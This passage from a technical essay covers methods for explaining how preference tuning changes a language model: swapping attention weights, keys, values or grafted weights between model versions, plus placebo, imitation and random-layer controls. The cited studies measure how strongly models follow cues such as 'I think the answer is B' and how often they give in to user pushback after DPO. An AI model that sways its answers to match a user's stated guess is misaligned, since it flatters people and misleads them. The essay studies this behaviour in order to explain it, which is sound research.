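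R is also unstable when the two models behave almost alike, because the denominator is close to zero. Gupta and Gupta (2026), in *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery*, therefore give the underlying figures along with their version of R. They used DPO to train Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct to follow passages that contradict what it has memorised. On one set of questions, the share of answers that followed the passage rose from 46.7% to 75.9%. They also computed a steering vector from the original model. Adding it to that model raised the share to 58.4%, recovering 40% of DPO's gain. At the strongest setting that passed all their side-effect checks, it recovered 35%. Because the vector changes the residual stream, these results don't show how much of the gain comes from attention.

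### Placebo training and other controls

Any further training will move some attention weights. To measure this drift, the researcher can train a placebo model on the same pairs after swapping the preferred and rejected labels in a random half of them. The text, the loss and the number of steps stay the same, but the data no longer contain a consistent preference. If this model's attention weights shift the reference model's log-odds as much as the DPO model's do, preferences can't explain the effect. The comparison should use the shifts themselves rather than R, which would mean little if the placebo model behaved much like the reference model.

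A second control model gets SFT on only the preferred responses. It learns from the same good answers without comparing them to worse ones, so it shows how much of the change comes from imitation. Such controls can change the measured effect. In Gupta and Gupta's study, SFT on examples with contradictory passages improved the model's use of context by 6.3 percentage points on average. The gain was only 4.4 points over a model that had SFT without such examples, so about 30% of the original gain didn't depend on the contradictory passages.

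The researcher should repeat all of this training with several random seeds. A change of 40% means little if one seed gives 10% and another 70%.

For longer replies, the comparison is also fairer if both models read text that neither of them wrote. If the tuned model wrote the reply, the reference model is reading text it might never have produced, and its attention could differ for that reason. Text from another source reduces this problem, although it may still be more probable under one model than the other.

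### When a swap damages the model

A patched model combines parts that were never trained together. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models, warns that patching can produce activations unlike any the model normally has. The reference model's later layers were trained on mixtures of values weighted by its own attention, so they may work poorly when the values are weighted differently.

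Replacing a model's stored keys and values with those of another model can severely disrupt its output. Loos and Eberle (2026), in *KV-Cache Patching*, swapped the stored keys and values of earlier tokens between three instruct models and versions of them fine-tuned on narrow tasks. One task was to convert spoken-style requests into structured commands. When the versions fine-tuned for this task received the original models' keys and values throughout, between 17% and 41% of their responses got stuck in repetition loops.

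Less obvious damage could look like success. In the invented example, a swap that made the reference model give B and C equal probability would produce log-odds of 0 and an R of 33%, only slightly below the 40% for attention weights. A researcher should check that B and C still receive most of the probability and that the model still answers the bare question correctly. Swapping the same number of randomly chosen layers gives a baseline for general disruption, and putting a model's own attention weights back into it should change nothing.

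### Swapping weights instead of activations

Weight grafting avoids copying stored activations, though it too creates a model that no one trained. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) replace chosen weight matrices in a pretrained model with those from its fine-tuned version. They can limit the replacement to certain tokens. The grafted model then computes its own activations. Patching a hidden state overwrites everything that earlier layers put there, whereas a graft changes only how the chosen component processes its input.

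In one experiment, four models were fine-tuned on invented facts about which actors appeared together in films. Using the fine-tuned weights only on the first actor's name and the last token before the answer recovered nearly all of the fully fine-tuned model's accuracy. Using them everywhere else recovered almost none of it.

The researchers also trained a control model on sentences of the same kind but without the facts in question. In Gemma and Llama, this model could recall most of the facts once they replaced its attention output matrices and MLP blocks, both at the last token, with those from the model trained on the facts. Replacing the query, key and value matrices as well added little. Without the control model, they could easily have attributed changes in attention to the new facts when those changes came from learning the sentence format.

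For preference tuning, the most useful graft would put only the DPO model's query and key matrices into the SFT model. If this graft recovered 5% of the change while copying the attention weights recovered 40%, most of the shift in attention would have come from changes in the heads' inputs. Grafts can also damage a model. Nief and colleagues found that some grafted models gave most of their probability to common tokens such as "the". They studied only SFT on facts, so we can't infer from their results what grafting would show for preference tuning.

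### The closest experiment so far

In *Many Biases, One Circuit*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) swapped attention weights between versions of a model from successive training stages. They know of no earlier study that did this to explain a change in behaviour. They compared the DPO versions of Tülu-3-8B and OLMo-2-7B with the versions after the final RLVR stage. In their main tests, RLVR increased the effect of cues such as "I think the answer is B" on the probability of B by about 7.5 percentage points in both models.

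They then had each version use the other's queries, keys, values or attention weights in six middle layers. The table gives the share of the difference that each swap moved, with one figure for each direction:

| Copied in the six middle layers | Tülu-3-8B | OLMo-2-7B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attention weights | 0.72 and 0.73 | 0.61 and 0.62 |
| Queries only | 0.50 and 0.46 | 0.57 and 0.54 |
| Keys only | 0.45 and 0.35 | 0.22 and 0.24 |
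| Value vectors only | 0.38 and 0.33 | 0.21 and 0.28 |

Answers to questions without a cue stayed correct under the attention swap, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. In each model, swapping attention in twenty random sets of six layers moved less than 0.3 of the difference. But Gupta and colleagues designed that control after an earlier one had failed their own rule. In the earlier control, two random sets in Tülu that included layer 17 moved 0.63 to 0.74, about as much as the middle layers. They left layer 17 out of the second control because it contains a head important for cue-following. Swapping layer 17 alone moved 0.68 and 0.64 of the difference. Swapping it together with the middle layers moved 0.88 and 0.89, far less than the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that both swaps affect much of the same process.

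The swap copies attention to every token, so it alone doesn't show that attention to the cue is responsible. In another test, Gupta and colleagues scaled only the middle layers' attention to the cue, choosing the amount without looking at the answers. This moved 0.75 to 0.99 of the difference. Their target was how often certain later heads attended most to the cued letter, which partly reflects the answer the model is about to give, but the two tests still agree. An attention map could have suggested the opposite in OLMo, where those later heads gave slightly less total attention to the cue's text after RLVR, even though the cue had more effect.

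In Tülu, adding one fixed vector to the queries in each middle layer had about the same effect as copying the actual queries (0.51 and 0.50). A simple shift inside the network can therefore change how a model uses its prompt. Both methods had smaller effects in OLMo (0.23 and 0.24), so the change there seems to depend more on the text.

The experiment measured changes in probability rather than log-odds, so some of the rise might reflect lower confidence in the right answer, although the researchers found no reliable fall in confidence on questions without a cue. They also didn't swap MLP activations, so the neurons' share of the effect is unknown. The main limit is that the training stage they studied was RLVR, whose effect on attention may not match that of DPO or of reinforcement learning from human rankings.

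Other swaps between models copy more than attention weights. Chaudhury, for example, replaced whole hidden states. Loos and Eberle, who used supervised fine-tuning, copied keys and values together and found that this was usually enough to transfer habits such as always answering in German, but not skills such as extracting records.

The swap between an SFT model and its DPO version therefore still has to be done, and it needs a pair whose behaviour clearly differs. Gupta and colleagues found no significant change in the effect of cues from SFT to DPO in Zephyr, an open model without a reinforcement learning stage, so there would be little for a swap to explain. OLMo-3-7B looks more suitable, because Blank and colleagues found that it gave in to pushback much more often after DPO than after SFT. The researcher would have to give both versions the same first answer and the same challenge from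 the user before swapping their attention weights.
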